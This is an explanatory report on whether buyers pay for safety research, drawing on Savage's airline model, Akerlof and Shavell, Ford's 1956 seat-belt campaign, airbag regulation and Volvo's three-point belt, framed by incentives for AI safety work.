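# Marketable safety research in cars, aviation and medicines, and what it implies for AI developers

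## What it means for safety to be marketable

Marketable safety is safety work whose cost a firm can expect to recover through sales, prices or contracts because buyers value the result. If a car maker designs a stronger cabin and sells more cars because of it, buyers have paid for the research. Firms may also make their products safer because the law requires it, because accidents would be expensive, or because their engineers care about safety. A cabin strengthened only because a regulator ordered it protects passengers just as well, but the improvement did not come from customer demand.

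Commercial demand of this kind is one proposed explanation for the growth of safety research in artificial intelligence (AI). Aschenbrenner argued in *Want to win the AGI race?* that a developer's ability to align a very capable system, meaning to get it to pursue what its developers and users intend, could well be what limits its deployment, so a solution might be worth a great deal of money. The usual supporting example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training pushes the model towards the answers they prefer. Researchers first developed the technique for safety, as Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024) point out in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, and it also made models more helpful to users.

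Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Thirty-one were about making better use of human feedback, and none were about the risks of AI systems interacting with one another. The count leaves out unpublished work, which may be considerable. The reviewers did not expect companies to gain much more incentive to study the risks of such interactions. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) argues that commercial motives may also deter companies from studying or publicizing harms that would hurt sales of products already in use.

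The AI industry is too young for its own record to show how much safety work customer demand can support. The record is longer in older industries, where makers of cars, aircraft, engines and medicines have sometimes paid for safety research because buyers valued it, and sometimes acted only after courts or regulators stepped in.

The hypothesis to test against those records is that demand pays for safety that buyers can see and measure, while rare catastrophic harm needs regulation. A visible risk, in this sense, is one frequent or well tested enough for a buyer, or someone the buyer trusts, to compare products on it before purchase. A rare catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm, too infrequent for buyers or ordinary testing to reveal its size. Either half of the hypothesis could turn out wrong. Buyers might ignore a risk they could easily have seen, or customers might press a firm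 into reducing a rare catastrophic risk with no rule behind them. Four questions help to sort the cases:

- Who bears the harm: the buyer, the firm, or someone outside the sale?
- Can buyers see the risk before they buy?
- Can the firm itself measure the risk before sale?
- What did outside rules, from courts or regulators, add?

### Savage's model of safety and price

The economist Ian Savage, in *Competition on the Basis of Safety?*, set out a model of how much safety a firm will choose to sell. He wrote it for airlines, but the reasoning carries over to most products that can injure the people who buy them. A buyer's gain from a flight is

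U = v − θ(1 − S) − p

where S is the chance that the flight ends without an accident, so that 1 − S is the chance of an accident. The term v is the value of the trip apart from safety, θ (theta) is the buyer's dislike of being in an accident, expressed in money, and p is the fare. The buyer picks the airline that offers the largest U, and does not fly if every airline's U is negative.

The airline's expected safety cost per flight is

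ESC(S) = e(S) + (1 − S)D

Here e(S) is spending on prevention, such as pilot training and maintenance. It rises more and more steeply as S approaches 1. D is the airline's own loss in an accident: the wrecked aircraft, the compensation it must legally pay, higher insurance premiums, and the fares lost when passengers stay away.

When safety is poor, a little more prevention costs less than the crashes it prevents, so total cost falls as S rises. Total cost stops falling where e′(S) = D, when one more unit of safety costs as much in prevention as it saves in expected losses. Savage calls this level S<sub>min</sub>. No sensible airline would knowingly go below it, because more safety would both cut its costs and please its passengers. Some safety therefore pays for itself even if passengers never think about it.

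Above S<sub>min</sub>, each further unit of safety costs the airline more than it saves, by e′(S) − D. Someone has to cover the difference, and passengers who can see S will do so. A unit of extra safety is worth θ to each of them, so each will accept a fare up to θ higher. With n passengers who share the same θ, the improvement earns money as long as

nθ > e′(S) − D

At S<sub>min</sub> the right-hand side is zero, so if passengers dislike accidents at all, the airline will provide more safety than this. It adds safety until the rising cost of further prevention equals what passengers will pay for it. In the model, marketable safety is the safety added beyond S<sub>min</sub>.

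Passengers differ in θ, and the model allows a safer, more expensive airline (H) to share a route with a less safe, cheaper one (L). A passenger prefers the safer airline when θ is greater than (p<sub>H</sub> − p<sub>L</sub>)/(S<sub>H</sub> − S<sub>L</sub>), the extra fare divided by the extra safety. Savage shows that both airlines do better this way than if they offered the same safety, because they could then compete only on price. Theory thus predicts that airlines will compete openly on safety, but mainstream airlines mostly avoid doing so.

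The main reason is that passengers cannot see S. If they cannot tell one airline's safety from another's, the fare they are willing to pay depends on what they believe about airlines in general, and one airline cannot change that belief much by spending more on maintenance. Its fare stays the same, and it bears the whole of e′(S) − D itself. The most profitable level of safety is then S<sub>min</sub>. In the extreme case every airline chooses that level, which Savage calls a "race for the bottom". He does not think this describes real airlines, partly because passengers can at least recognize a notoriously bad one.

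Buyers also tend to overestimate how often airliners crash. In a simple model with one seller, this can reduce the amount of safety they pay for, because passengers who misjudge the risk give the firm too little credit for its precautions. But people dread air crashes far more than most other dangers, which raises θ and favours safety. Moses and Savage (1990), in *Aviation Deregulation and Safety*, therefore warn against assuming that firms will always provide too little safety. In some models, a firm chooses more safety to build a reputation.

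All of this assumes that the airline knows its own S, which Savage also doubts. Accidents in complex systems usually happen when several defences fail together. Managers can decide how many defences to pay for, but they cannot work out exactly how much risk remains. A manager who trims a maintenance budget may take the airline below the level of safety it meant to offer without anyone noticing for years. A firm that cannot measure an improvement will also struggle to convince a buyer of it, so this report treats measurement before sale as a separate question.

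Even when buyers can see how safe a product is, its supplier may not be paid the full value of that safety. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models a company that supplies a language model to competing businesses, such as travel agencies that run a chatbot. The businesses bear the cost when the chatbot gives bad advice, so they will pay more for a safer model, which gives the supplier a reason to invest in safety even though it is not liable. But the supplier and the businesses bargain over the fee, so the supplier collects only part of the value its safety work creates and may invest less than would be best for the whole industry's profits. The analysis covers lower-impact errors and excludes catastrophic risks.

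### Information asymmetry

Savage's unseen S is a case of information asymmetry, where the seller knows more about a product than the buyer can find out. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, using second-hand cars. Owners learn over time whether their car is good, but buyers cannot tell, so good and bad cars sell at the same price. That price gives owners of good cars little reason to sell.

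In Akerlof's numerical example, this problem eliminates the market entirely. Suppose that the quality of cars is spread evenly between 0 and 2, that an owner values a car at its quality, and that a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality. Every car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner, so all of them should be sold. But at a price p, only owners who value their cars at less than p will sell. The average quality on offer is then p/2, which a buyer values at three-quarters of p, so no buyer will pay p, whatever p is.

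Unlike someone selling a used car, a firm that does safety research decides how good to make its product, but the incentive is similar. When buyers judge by the average, a seller who improves quality raises the whole group's reputation and keeps little of the reward. Akerlof listed several institutions that counteract this problem, including guarantees, brand names and licensing. A brand name works because disappointed customers can stop buying. This gives a firm a strong reason to avoid selling brakes that wear out early, since thousands of drivers will find out within a few years, but a much weaker reason to prevent a failure that may never happen in the product's lifetime.

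### External harm and judgment-proof firms

External harm falls on people who neither bought nor sold the product, such as residents under a flight path, an example Moses and Savage give. Better information does not help these people, because even a passenger who knew exactly how safe an airline was would have little selfish reason to pay to protect a stranger's house. In Savage's equations, the residents have no θ because they buy no ticket. Their losses count only through D, and only to the extent that the law makes the airline pay.

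Whether safety is marketable also depends on whether people can trace harm to a product. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* contrasts transport, where a crash is fairly easy to attribute to a product and damages the maker's reputation at once, with social media, where researchers still dispute the harms. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, AI firms have less incentive to prevent diffuse, delayed and hard-to-trace harms. One of its examples is the use of AI to make fake intimate images. Much of the harm falls on the victim, who may never have used the product.

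Courts can bring external harm into D by making firms pay for it, but only up to what a firm owns. A firm is judgment-proof if its assets are too small to pay for the harm it could cause, so the threat of damages deters it too little. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) explains that someone with assets of $30,000 will treat an accident that creates $100,000 of liability like one that creates $30,000, since either would take everything. For the same reason, an electricity company with assets of $100 million might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses, and then spend too little on making it safe.

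In Savage's terms, limited assets cap D. This lowers the level of safety at which e′(S) = D, so less safety pays for itself. The problem is milder under a negligence rule, where a firm that takes proper care owes nothing, than under strict liability, where it pays for any accident it causes. Firms with limited assets also may not buy insurance. If the owner with $30,000 bought cover for the full $100,000, 70% of the premium would go towards losses that the victims would otherwise bear.

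### A worked example

In a hypothetical case, a company worth $1 billion sells a product that has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing a disaster. The disaster would cost society $100 billion and bankrupt the company, which can lose no more than it is worth. For $10 million, the company could cut the risk for one year to 1 in 10,000.

| | Society | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the disaster happens | $100 billion | $1 billion |
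| Expected loss in the year, without the measure | $100 million | $1 million |
| Expected loss in the year, with the measure | $10 million | $0.1 million |
| Value of the measure | $90 million | $0.9 million |
| Value after paying the $10 million | +$80 million | −$9.1 million |

The measure's benefit to society is nine times its cost, but the company would gain less than a tenth of that cost, so a company that looks only at expected profit will turn it down.

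Customers could in principle make up the missing $9.1 million, but only if they were the ones at risk and believed in the improvement. The cut in risk would be worth just enough to them if about $10 billion of the $100 billion would fall on them, but not if nearly all of it would fall on strangers. The company's record would hardly help to persuade them, because it would very probably go ten years without a disaster either way. The chance is 99.0 per cent without the measure and 99.9 per cent with it in place every year.

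Suppose the law required full liability insurance, as Shavell suggests, and some insurer could carry it. On the same figures, a fair premium would be $100 million a year without the measure and $10 million with it. If the insurer could check whether the company had taken the measure, taking it would save the company $90 million a year in premiums. If the insurer could not check, the premium would be the same either way, and the company would lose even the $0.9 million incentive it had without insurance. A company that could not afford the premium would have to stop selling the product. On Shavell's reasoning, that may be the right result, since the product's expected harm is real whether or not anyone pays for it.

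Another remedy is to require a minimum level of assets. This screens out companies with too little to lose, but Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, cautions that it can also keep out some that ought to be allowed to operate. As he explains in his earlier article, a company might be able to pay for the harm it causes on average but not own enough to cover the worst case.

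A regulator could instead require the $10 million measure. This works if the regulator knows that the measure exists and can tell whether the company has adopted it, which may be difficult with a new technology. Even with the measure in place, the product causes $10 million of expected harm a year, of which the company bears $100,000. The company may therefore keep selling a product that it would withdraw if it had to pay the full amount.

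## Ford's 1956 safety campaign and the claim that safety does not sell

Ford used safety to market its 1956 models, and many in the car industry concluded from the attempt that "safety doesn't sell". Ronan (1979) concluded the opposite in *Seat Belts*, a history for the US Department of Transportation. Ford's sales figures are too weak as evidence to settle the matter, but the options its buyers ordered are more informative.

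### The Lifeguard package

The research behind the campaign began in aviation. In the early 1940s Hugh DeHaven started a programme at Cornell University that studied why people in plane crashes were injured, rather than why planes crashed. A decade later his group turned to cars. Police officers and doctors in sample areas filled in detailed forms on every wreck. The first results, in December 1954, showed that ejection more than doubled the risk of significant injury, contrary to the popular belief that it was safer to be thrown clear. The Cornell researchers suggested stronger door latches and seat belts.

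Ford had run its own crash-injury project since 1951. In 1955 its engineers compared 81 crashed cars with belts to 81 without, matching them for make, weight, speed and type of accident, and found about 60% less injury with belts. The sample was small, but Ford had a way to measure the benefit before it put belts on sale. Ford and Chrysler also gave Cornell's project $600,000 between 1955 and 1957, half of the project's budget. General Motors (GM) refused to contribute.

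Robert McNamara, the vice-president in charge of the Ford Division, won over colleagues who thought any mention of accidents would hurt sales. He told them that the government would step in if the industry did not act. Ronan thinks McNamara cared about safety for its own sake, but McNamara also had a commercial motive. GM had restyled its Chevrolets for 1956, while Ford had hardly changed its cars and expected a very bad year.

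The "Lifeguard" package had three standard features: door latches that held in a crash, a deep-dish steering wheel that collapsed slowly when the driver hit it, and a mirror with a plastic backing to hold broken glass. Seat belts were optional, as was padding for the dashboard and sun visors. The padding cost $16, or $25 with belts. Ford did not know whether the public wanted belts, and fitting five at $5 each to the 1.5 million cars it expected to sell would have cost $37.5 million.

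Ford raised its advertising budget by 30% to $21.8 million and set aside a third of it for safety. In live television tests, a crane lifted a car by its seat belt. Dealers received brochures that compared pictures of crashed Fords and Chevrolets. The rest of the advertising promoted styling and performance as usual, so the campaign never tested whether safety alone would sell cars.

GM's engineers believed that safety meant preventing accidents, and that this was the job of drivers, police and road builders. In 1955 a committee of the industry's trade association, chaired by GM's safety engineer, concluded that belts were "not essential for safe driving" and that it would be unethical to recommend them before more was known. Ford and Chrysler rejected the findings, and the association never released the report. But by late 1955 GM was offering belts as an option too. Ronan credits Ford's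 advertising with forcing its competitors to pay attention to safety.

Chevrolet outsold Ford from the start of the season and pulled further ahead in late December. In late January 1956, Ford's top management ordered the public relations department to play down safety. New advertisements without the safety theme appeared in March, and by late summer Ford's advertising did not mention safety at all. But Ford kept the Lifeguard name and features until at least the 1959 model year, according to Mac's Motor City Garage's *1956 Ford Lifeguard Design, Pioneer in Auto Safety*.

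### What the sales figures can show

Ronan's market-share figures do not support the story that safety hurt Ford's sales, but the story has lasted. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* calls the safety package "a miserable failure".

| Share of new US car registrations (%) | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ford Motor Company, all brands | 30.9 | 27.6 | 28.4 |
| Ford brand only | 25.3 | 21.9 | 23.1 |
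| GM, all brands | 50.7 | 50.8 | 50.8 |
| Chevrolet only | 25.6 | 22.8 | 26.3 |
| Chrysler, all brands | 12.9 | 16.8 | 15.5 |

Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% from 1955 to 1956, but the whole industry's fell by 26.6%, and Ford's market share rose slightly. Its share was lower than in 1954, but Ronan considers that year a poor benchmark because Chrysler's sales had collapsed and Ford had picked up many of its customers.

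The comparison by brand is less favorable to Ford. Chevrolet gained 3.5 percentage points of market share in 1956 and the Ford brand gained 1.2, so Ford's managers did see their main rival gain more. But GM's total share did not change, so its other brands lost about as much as Chevrolet gained. Chevrolet also had new styling and a wider choice of models, and either could explain its lead.

None of this proves that the campaign helped, because nobody knows how many cars Ford would have sold without it. Some Ford Division officials believed the campaign had sold about 200,000 more cars than expected, but that number depends on the company's own forecast, and Ronan takes it from the consumer advocate Ralph Nader and a 1972 doctoral dissertation. In 1957, after Ford had gone back to advertising style and performance, its market share rose again, to 30.4%. Neither the 1956 rise nor the 1957 rise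 is good evidence of whether advertising safety helped or hurt sales.

Orders for optional equipment are better evidence, because customers had to pay for it separately. According to a Ford press release, buyers ordered padding on 45% of 1956 Fords and belts on 14%. Another count, from the same dissertation, puts belts at 11.2%. Ford pointed out that only 25% of buyers had ordered automatic transmission in its first year and 4% had ordered power steering, although the comparison favors padding, which cost only $16. The belt figure may understate demand. McNamara told a congressional subcommittee that Ford suddenly needed 1,000 buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, and could not keep its dealers stocked.

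In a Ford questionnaire, 14% of 1956 buyers named safety as their most important reason for choosing the car. At the Chicago Automobile Show, 31% of visitors who said they would like to buy a Ford gave safety as the main reason. These surveys are weaker evidence, because some respondents might have wanted a Ford anyway and repeated a reason they had heard in its advertising.

A sizeable minority of buyers would therefore pay for safety equipment, though at least six in seven went without belts. It is still unclear whether the safety work was marketable in the sense of recovering its cost. Ford supplied the belts and padding at cost, so the orders contributed nothing towards research or advertising. Ford could recover that money only by selling more cars, and it is impossible to tell from the sales figures whether it did.

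Buyers also had trouble judging the quality of safety equipment. Early in 1956 the magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands of seat belt, and 26 failed, with broken buckles, torn stitching and slipping webbing. The failures included belts that Chevrolet and Pontiac offered as options. Customers could not have found these faults by looking, which is Akerlof's problem of hidden quality. They also had no crash-test ratings to help them compare whole cars.

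Another explanation for Ford's retreat is pressure from GM. Nader wrote that a GM executive telephoned Ford's vice-president of sales in December 1955 to object to the campaign, and that GM also appealed to former GM men in Ford's management. Ronan gives the same details but cites Nader for them. If Nader was right, a competitor helped end the campaign before it was clear how buyers had responded to it.

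### The 1966 law

Over the next ten years, political pressure did more than advertising to put seat belts into American cars. Albaum, a former insurance executive whose company supported airbags, traces the change in *Safety Sells* (2005) and does not claim to be neutral. In 1961, the major manufacturers responded to a New York State law by announcing that they would fit anchorages for lap belts in all 1962 models. They made front lap belts standard from January 1964. Meanwhile, deaths on American roads rose from 38,000 in 1960 to 53,000 in 1966.

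Nader published *Unsafe at Any Speed* in late 1965, after a summer of Senate hearings on traffic safety. The book opened with an attack on GM's Corvair, then discussed the "second collision", in which the occupants of a crashing car strike its interior. Nader argued that engineers could make this collision survivable more easily than anyone could make millions of drivers careful. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and when this became public, its president apologized to him before a Senate subcommittee. Both houses of Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act unanimously, and President Johnson signed it in September 1966.

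The Senate committee that reported on the bill said it could not judge whether safety sold. It objected to the industry's belief that safety did not sell, because that belief had led companies to spend too little on safety engineering. The committee also thought that an individual buyer was "incapable of evaluating the comparative safety of competing model cars". This argument from information asymmetry would justify regulation even if every buyer cared about safety.

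The Act required the government to set safety standards for all new cars. The belt standard, issued in 1967, took effect with the first group of federal standards in January 1968. Most front-seat passengers already had belts by then, but few wore them. Volvo's three-point belt did not become common in American cars until the 1970s.

### Lives saved, and Peltzman's objection

In *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies*, Charles Kahane of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) later estimated that the new equipment saved 613,501 lives between 1960 and 2012. Seat belts account for 329,715 of these, energy-absorbing steering assemblies for 79,989 and better door locks for 42,135.

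The method works backwards from recorded deaths. Suppose that 1,000 drivers would die in a certain type of frontal crash in cars with 1960 equipment. By NHTSA's estimates, better steering columns would save 121 of them, three-point belts another 369 and airbags another 129, leaving 381 deaths. So if the records show 381 deaths of belted drivers in modern cars, Kahane infers that the three technologies prevented 619 more deaths.

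This total includes equipment that manufacturers fitted before any rule required it, so it does not measure the effect of regulation alone. For example, manufacturers generally improved door locks in the 1960s, after Cornell's findings, and the government later adopted the industry's standards. But safety equipment saved few lives while it was left to manufacturers and buyers. The estimate for 1967, the last year before the federal standards, is 509 lives. It reached 4,040 in 1978 and then stalled as belt use fell. The largest increase, from 4,835 lives in 1984 to 11,292 in 1988, came when states passed laws requiring seat belt use.

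These figures also cast doubt on Ronan's claim that Ford's reversal caused a ten-year delay that led to 200,000 deaths. That total is Ford's estimate that general use of belts would save 20,000 lives a year, multiplied by ten. But cars stay on the road for years, so belts in new cars would have spread slowly, and most people left their belts unfastened. Even with the federal rule in force, all the technologies together were saving only a few thousand lives a year a decade later.

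The economist Sam Peltzman doubted that the car safety rules of the 1960s had saved anyone. In *Regulation of Automobile Safety* (1975), he argued that drivers who feel better protected take more risks. Winston and Maheshri (2016) trace this "offset hypothesis" to a 1970 article by Lave and Weber, and credit Peltzman with the first rigorous application of it to those rules. If new equipment cuts a driver's chance of dying in a crash by 20%, and drivers respond by having 25% more crashes, the number of drivers killed stays the same, since 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. But pedestrians face 25% more crashes with no new protection, so safety equipment that benefits the buyer would harm others.

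Peltzman tested the idea on national trends in road deaths, allowing for economic and other influences. He concluded that regulation had not reduced total deaths, because deaths among people outside cars had offset any gain for people inside them. But he thought it plausible that regulation had made accidents less harmful to drivers than market forces would have. The dispute was over how drivers responded, and his argument does not support the idea that buyers would have obtained the same equipment anyway.

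Later work has mostly gone against the strong version of the argument. *A critical analysis of Peltzman's "The effects of automobile safety regulation"* (Robertson, 1977) cited several researchers who had found that seat belts and the new designs substantially reduced deaths among car occupants. *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour* (Crandall and Graham, 1984) found some offsetting in national data, but the engineering gains appeared to be much larger. *A Note On Peltzman's Theory Of Offsetting Consumer Behavior* (Garbacz, 1985) re-estimated Peltzman's model with richer data and found little or no offsetting.

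The main evidence that safer cars make drivers less careful comes from motor racing. *Estimating the Offsetting Effects of Driver Behavior in Response to Safety Regulation* found that Formula One drivers became more reckless as their cars became safer, and that the safety changes of 1963 to 1973 left driver casualties unchanged on average. Racing drivers have unusually strong reasons to turn extra safety into speed, so this finding is weak evidence about commuters. Kahane's estimate of 613,501 lives saved does not test for this effect, because it assumes that people would have driven the same way without the new equipment. If some drivers became less careful, the true number is smaller.

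### Airbags

Airbags were a second test of whether safety sells. An airbag inflates within a few hundredths of a second of a severe frontal crash and needs no action from the driver, which appealed to regulators who had seen people ignore their seat belts. GM offered airbags on full-size Oldsmobiles, Buicks and Cadillacs in the 1974 to 1976 model years, at prices between $181 and $300. It had the tooling to make 100,000 such cars a year, but Invention & Technology reports that it made 10,321 over the three years.

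*GM and Air Bag Decade Delay* accuses GM of discouraging interest in its few airbag cars while it lobbied to delay federal rules. Invention & Technology calls this charge "bizarre" given how much GM had invested. Booz, Allen and Hamilton's *A Retrospective Analysis of the General Motors Air Cushion Restraint System* (1983), which drew on GM documents and interviews with dealers and consumers, concluded that anyone marketing airbags would first have to calm the fears and doubts that led people to dismiss them as poor value. GM's own accident investigators found that in frontal crashes the bags reduced serious injuries to drivers by only 8 to 21%, while making lesser injuries such as bruises and fractures more common among passengers.

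Lee Iacocca, then president of Ford, said in 1972 that "safety doesn't sell". *'Safety Doesn't Sell'* includes the remark in its account of the Bricklin, a Canadian sports car built around safety. The Bricklin company failed in 1975.

The government had meanwhile proposed to require "passive restraints", devices that protect occupants without their having to do anything. White (1983) counted about 60 rulemaking notices on the subject in the Supreme Court's opinion in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm*. As an interim measure, regulators let manufacturers fit an interlock that stopped a car from starting until the front-seat occupants had fastened their belts. Drivers hated it, and in 1974 Congress barred regulators from requiring one. One transport secretary suspended the passive-restraint rule in 1976 because he expected public resistance. His successor restored it in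 1977, and the next administration cancelled it in 1981.

The reason for the cancellation shows how companies can weaken a safety rule while obeying it. The 1977 rule allowed either airbags or automatic belts, and NHTSA had assumed that 60% of new cars would have airbags. By 1981, manufacturers planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of new cars. Owners could easily detach most of these belts permanently, so NHTSA no longer expected the rule to bring much benefit. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled in 1983 that the agency should at least have considered requiring airbags, and remarked that the industry had waged "the regulatory equivalent of war" against airbags. A new rule in 1984 phased in passive restraints from the 1987 model year and again let manufacturers choose the device.

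This time carmakers adopted airbags. Chrysler, which Iacocca now ran, made driver airbags standard on six car lines in 1988, according to Automotive Fleet (1988), and then on all the cars it built in the United States. In February 1990, Stars and Stripes (1990) reported that Chrysler, "once a staunch opponent", was advertising its airbags, and that Ford had promised them for both front seats by the mid-1990s. Congress made airbags compulsory in 1991, when the market was already moving towards them.

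Albaum credits customers, who believed that airbags were safer than automatic belts. But the 1984 rule had removed their cheapest option, which made the extra price of an airbag easier to accept. In 1975 a buyer could avoid that price by choosing a car with ordinary belts. By 1990 every new car had to have some passive restraint, and the usual alternative to an airbag was an awkward automatic belt. Albaum adds that airbags later spread in Canada, Australia and much of Europe because customers asked for them, following favourable experience in the United States.

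Demand for safety eventually appeared, but not for the most effective device, the seat belt. In a 1989 GM study that Invention & Technology cites, belts alone cut deaths by about 42%, and adding an airbag raised this only to 47% for drivers. An airbag without a belt cut driver deaths by 18%. Yet only 11% of drivers wore belts in 1982, well over a decade after they became standard equipment.

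## Volvo's crash research and the three-point belt

The Swedish carmaker Volvo made seat belts standard equipment while Ford and GM were still selling them as extras. Its engineer Nils Bohlin designed a three-point belt, which Volvo began fitting to the front seats of its cars in Scandinavia in 1959, ten years before Swedish law required one. Volvo went on to build its brand on safety, which makes it the obvious counterexample to the claim that safety doesn't sell.

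### Origins in a power company

The research began with a customer, the Swedish state power company Vattenfall, which ran about 1,500 vehicles and had a sharp increase in travel accidents between 1953 and 1954. According to Vattenfall, it asked its vehicle suppliers for seat belts, but they feared that belts would make motorists think cars were dangerous. Two Vattenfall engineers, Bengt Odelgard and Per-Olof Weman, then designed a single diagonal chest strap and tested it by dropping cars with dummies inside from a crane. Even a large buyer that knew what it wanted had to do the research itself. *The Seat Belt* (Andreasson and Baeckstroem, 2000) describes Vattenfall's motive as occupational safety.

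A surgeon who advised Vattenfall persuaded Volvo's president, Gunnar Engellau, to adopt seat belts. Accounts of Engellau's motives differ. Volvo Cars' *3-point safety belt from Volvo* mentions that a relative of his had died in a crash, partly because of the diagonal belt's faults. SaabPlanet's *Swedish Flight Engineer Made the Cars Crash-Proof*, which relays an article from a Swedish history magazine, says he was looking for a selling point in the United States. Both may be true. In 1958 he hired Bohlin from Saab, where Bohlin had worked on ejection seats.

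### How the belt works

A lap belt holds the hips but lets the upper body swing forward into the steering wheel or dashboard. A diagonal belt holds the chest, but Volvo's investigators found that wearers could slide out underneath it or fly out of the car. Some manufacturers had already combined the two. In his US patent, *Safety belt*, Bohlin objected that these combined belts put much of the load on the seat's backrest, which could bend or tear loose, and that they pressed down on the spine.

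Bohlin's belt is a continuous strap anchored at three points to the body of the car rather than the seat. The strap starts behind one shoulder, crosses the chest to a fastening beside the opposite hip, slides through a metal loop, and returns across the hips to the floor. The wearer can fasten it with one hand and tighten the chest and hip sections with one adjustment. In a crash, it puts the force on the rib cage and pelvis, the strongest parts of the body.

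The two parts of the strap form a V that points at the floor, and the low, fixed fastening keeps the lap part on the pelvis. In a rival design, the Y-type, the buckle hung on a separate short strap, so the lap part could ride up into the soft abdomen. Bohlin (1981) writes in *Refinements of Restraint System Design* that several manufacturers chose the Y-type because it was easier to install and market. Researchers later reported frequent and serious abdominal injuries from it. Few buyers could have recognized the difference between the two designs in a showroom.

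### The study of 28,000 accidents

Volvo insured each new car it sold in Sweden against accident damage for five years, so crashed cars came back to its dealers and Volvo could question their owners. Bohlin (1967), in *A Statistical Analysis of 28,000 Accident Cases*, analysed more than 28,000 accidents involving 37,511 front-seat occupants, mostly in two car models. The three-point belt reduced injuries by 0 to 90%, depending on the speed of the crash and the type of injury. Unbelted occupants died at all speeds, but no belted occupant died in a crash below 60 mph.

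This study was observational. People chose whether to wear a belt, and on average they used only 26% of the belts available. If belt wearers also drove more carefully, their crashes would have been milder, and some of the belt's apparent benefit would have come from their caution. Comparing crashes at similar speeds removes part of this bias. Belt use also rose with age, as does the risk of injury, which would make the belt look less effective than it was. Chance may also partly explain the result for deaths below 60 mph. There were about three unbelted occupants for every belted one, so there would probably be more deaths among the unbelted even if belts had no effect.

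A smaller follow-up, *A Statistical Traffic Accident Analysis* (Asberg, 1973), found a weaker effect. In 1,505 crashes, 17.4% of belted drivers and 25.5% of unbelted ones were injured, a reduction of 32%. The reduction for front passengers was 36%. Asberg suggested that investigators were now counting trivial injuries such as muscle strain, and that the crashes were more severe. The rules for choosing cases could also have hidden some of the benefit. A crash with cheap repairs normally entered the study only if someone was hurt, so the study would have missed many minor crashes in which a belt prevented every injury.

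By 1981 Bohlin estimated that the belt reduced minor and moderate injuries by an average of 24%, and severe and fatal ones by 68%. Los Angeles Times' *Nils Bohlin, 82; Swede Invented Lifesaving 3-Point Car Safety Belt* also supports a large effect on deaths, citing an NHTSA estimate of at least 45%. Because Bohlin compared people in Volvos with other people in Volvos, his study provided good evidence for the belt, which any carmaker could fit, but no evidence that a Volvo was safer than another car with the same belt.

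### What Volvo did with the patent

Volvo patented the three-point belt, although Iowa DOT (2024), a US state transport department, wrote that it did not. *The life-saver that was only slowly accepted*, from the German patent office (DPMA), dates the Swedish application to 29 August 1958. Bohlin filed in the United States on 17 August 1959, and the patent issued there on 10 July 1962 with Volvo as its owner.

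Sources disagree on when Volvo let other carmakers use the patent. According to Volvo's own history, the company made it available to all carmakers "immediately". Volvo Cars' *Volvo's three-point safety belt turns 50* (2009) calls it an "open patent" that anyone could use free of charge. Lemelson-MIT's *Nils Bohlin* places the decision around 1963, when Volvo began fitting the belt to all its cars. These accounts date from decades later and cite no licence or announcement from the time. Bohlin's 1981 history describes other firms adopting his design but does not mention the terms. Truth or Fiction, a fact-checking site, traced a popular quotation about the belt having "more value as a free life-saving tool" to an article from 2013. The safest conclusion is that Volvo owned the patent and let rivals use it without payment from some point between 1959 and about 1963.

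The gift may also have cost Volvo less than the story suggests, because three-point belts already existed. The US patent cites a combined shoulder and lap belt from 1955, and the Swedish Intellectual Property Office's *Life-saving invention* reports that the office was unsure whether Bohlin's belt was new. Another Swedish firm, Bröderna Ottosson, had applied for a three-point patent in 1957. According to Autoliv's *Why not to wear a seatbelt?*, that patent became invalid in 1965, after a competitor showed that Saab's rally cars had used such belts earlier. Bohlin's claims were narrower, but a rival would have had grounds to fight a demand for royalties, or could have used the inferior Y-type belt instead.

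### The accident investigators

Volvo had formed a team to investigate accidents by 1958, and the study of 28,000 crashes led to a permanent research group. According to Volvo Cars, the group found its cases through the company's Swedish insurance arm, which received reports of about 50,000 accidents a year. Inspectors investigated those in which repairs cost more than a set amount, then 35,000 kronor. By 2010 the group had information on about 40,000 accidents and had analysed 2,100 in depth, Auto123 reported. In 2019 Volvo opened an online library of its safety research, which now has more than 160 papers. Outsiders can read the findings there, though the papers are not the crash records themselves.

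The investigators also studied whether people used the equipment. Bohlin thought comfort mattered as much as strength, because "regular people in cars don't want to be uncomfortable even for a minute". By Volvo's measurements, a retractor that took up the slack raised belt use by 24%, and a "fasten seat belt" reminder raised it by more than 60%. According to Bohlin's dates, Volvo repeatedly introduced belt equipment years before Swedish law required it.

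| Equipment | Standard in Volvos | Required in Sweden (model year) |
|---|---|---|
| Three-point belts, front | 1959 | 1969 |
| Belts, rear | 1967 | 1970 |
| Retractor belts, front | 1968 | 1974 |
| Retractor belts, rear | 1971 | 1975 |

Head restraints followed around 1970. In Asberg's sample of rear-end collisions, 20 of 126 drivers with a head restraint had neck injuries, compared with 16 of 45 without one. None of the injuries was severe. Volvo began working on side impacts in the 1970s, which led to its Side Impact Protection System. The company later used its accident records to adjust automatic braking.

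All this research dealt with common events. Volvo's guarantee led to 37,725 damage claims in Sweden in about a year, and 171 rear-end collisions were enough to show that a head restraint helped. The same method would help little against a failure that might happen once in the lifetime of a whole model range. The people at risk were also mostly Volvo's customers and their passengers, so the firm did not have to persuade anyone to pay for a stranger's safety.

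### Whether safety paid

Swedish buyers took to belts much faster than Ford's customers had. More than three-quarters of new cars in Sweden had them by 1961, according to DPMA, and the road authority estimated in 1962 that over 60% of all cars had some kind of belt in front. No law required belts, but the government helped buyers judge their quality. From 1958 manufacturers could submit a belt to an official crash test and advertise its approval. They could still sell unapproved belts, but Bohlin credits the scheme with driving poor designs off the market. American buyers in 1956 had no such help in avoiding faulty belts. In 1967 manufacturers pressed the Swedish authorities to issue rules for retractor belts, because they had developed good ones and wanted official approval for them.

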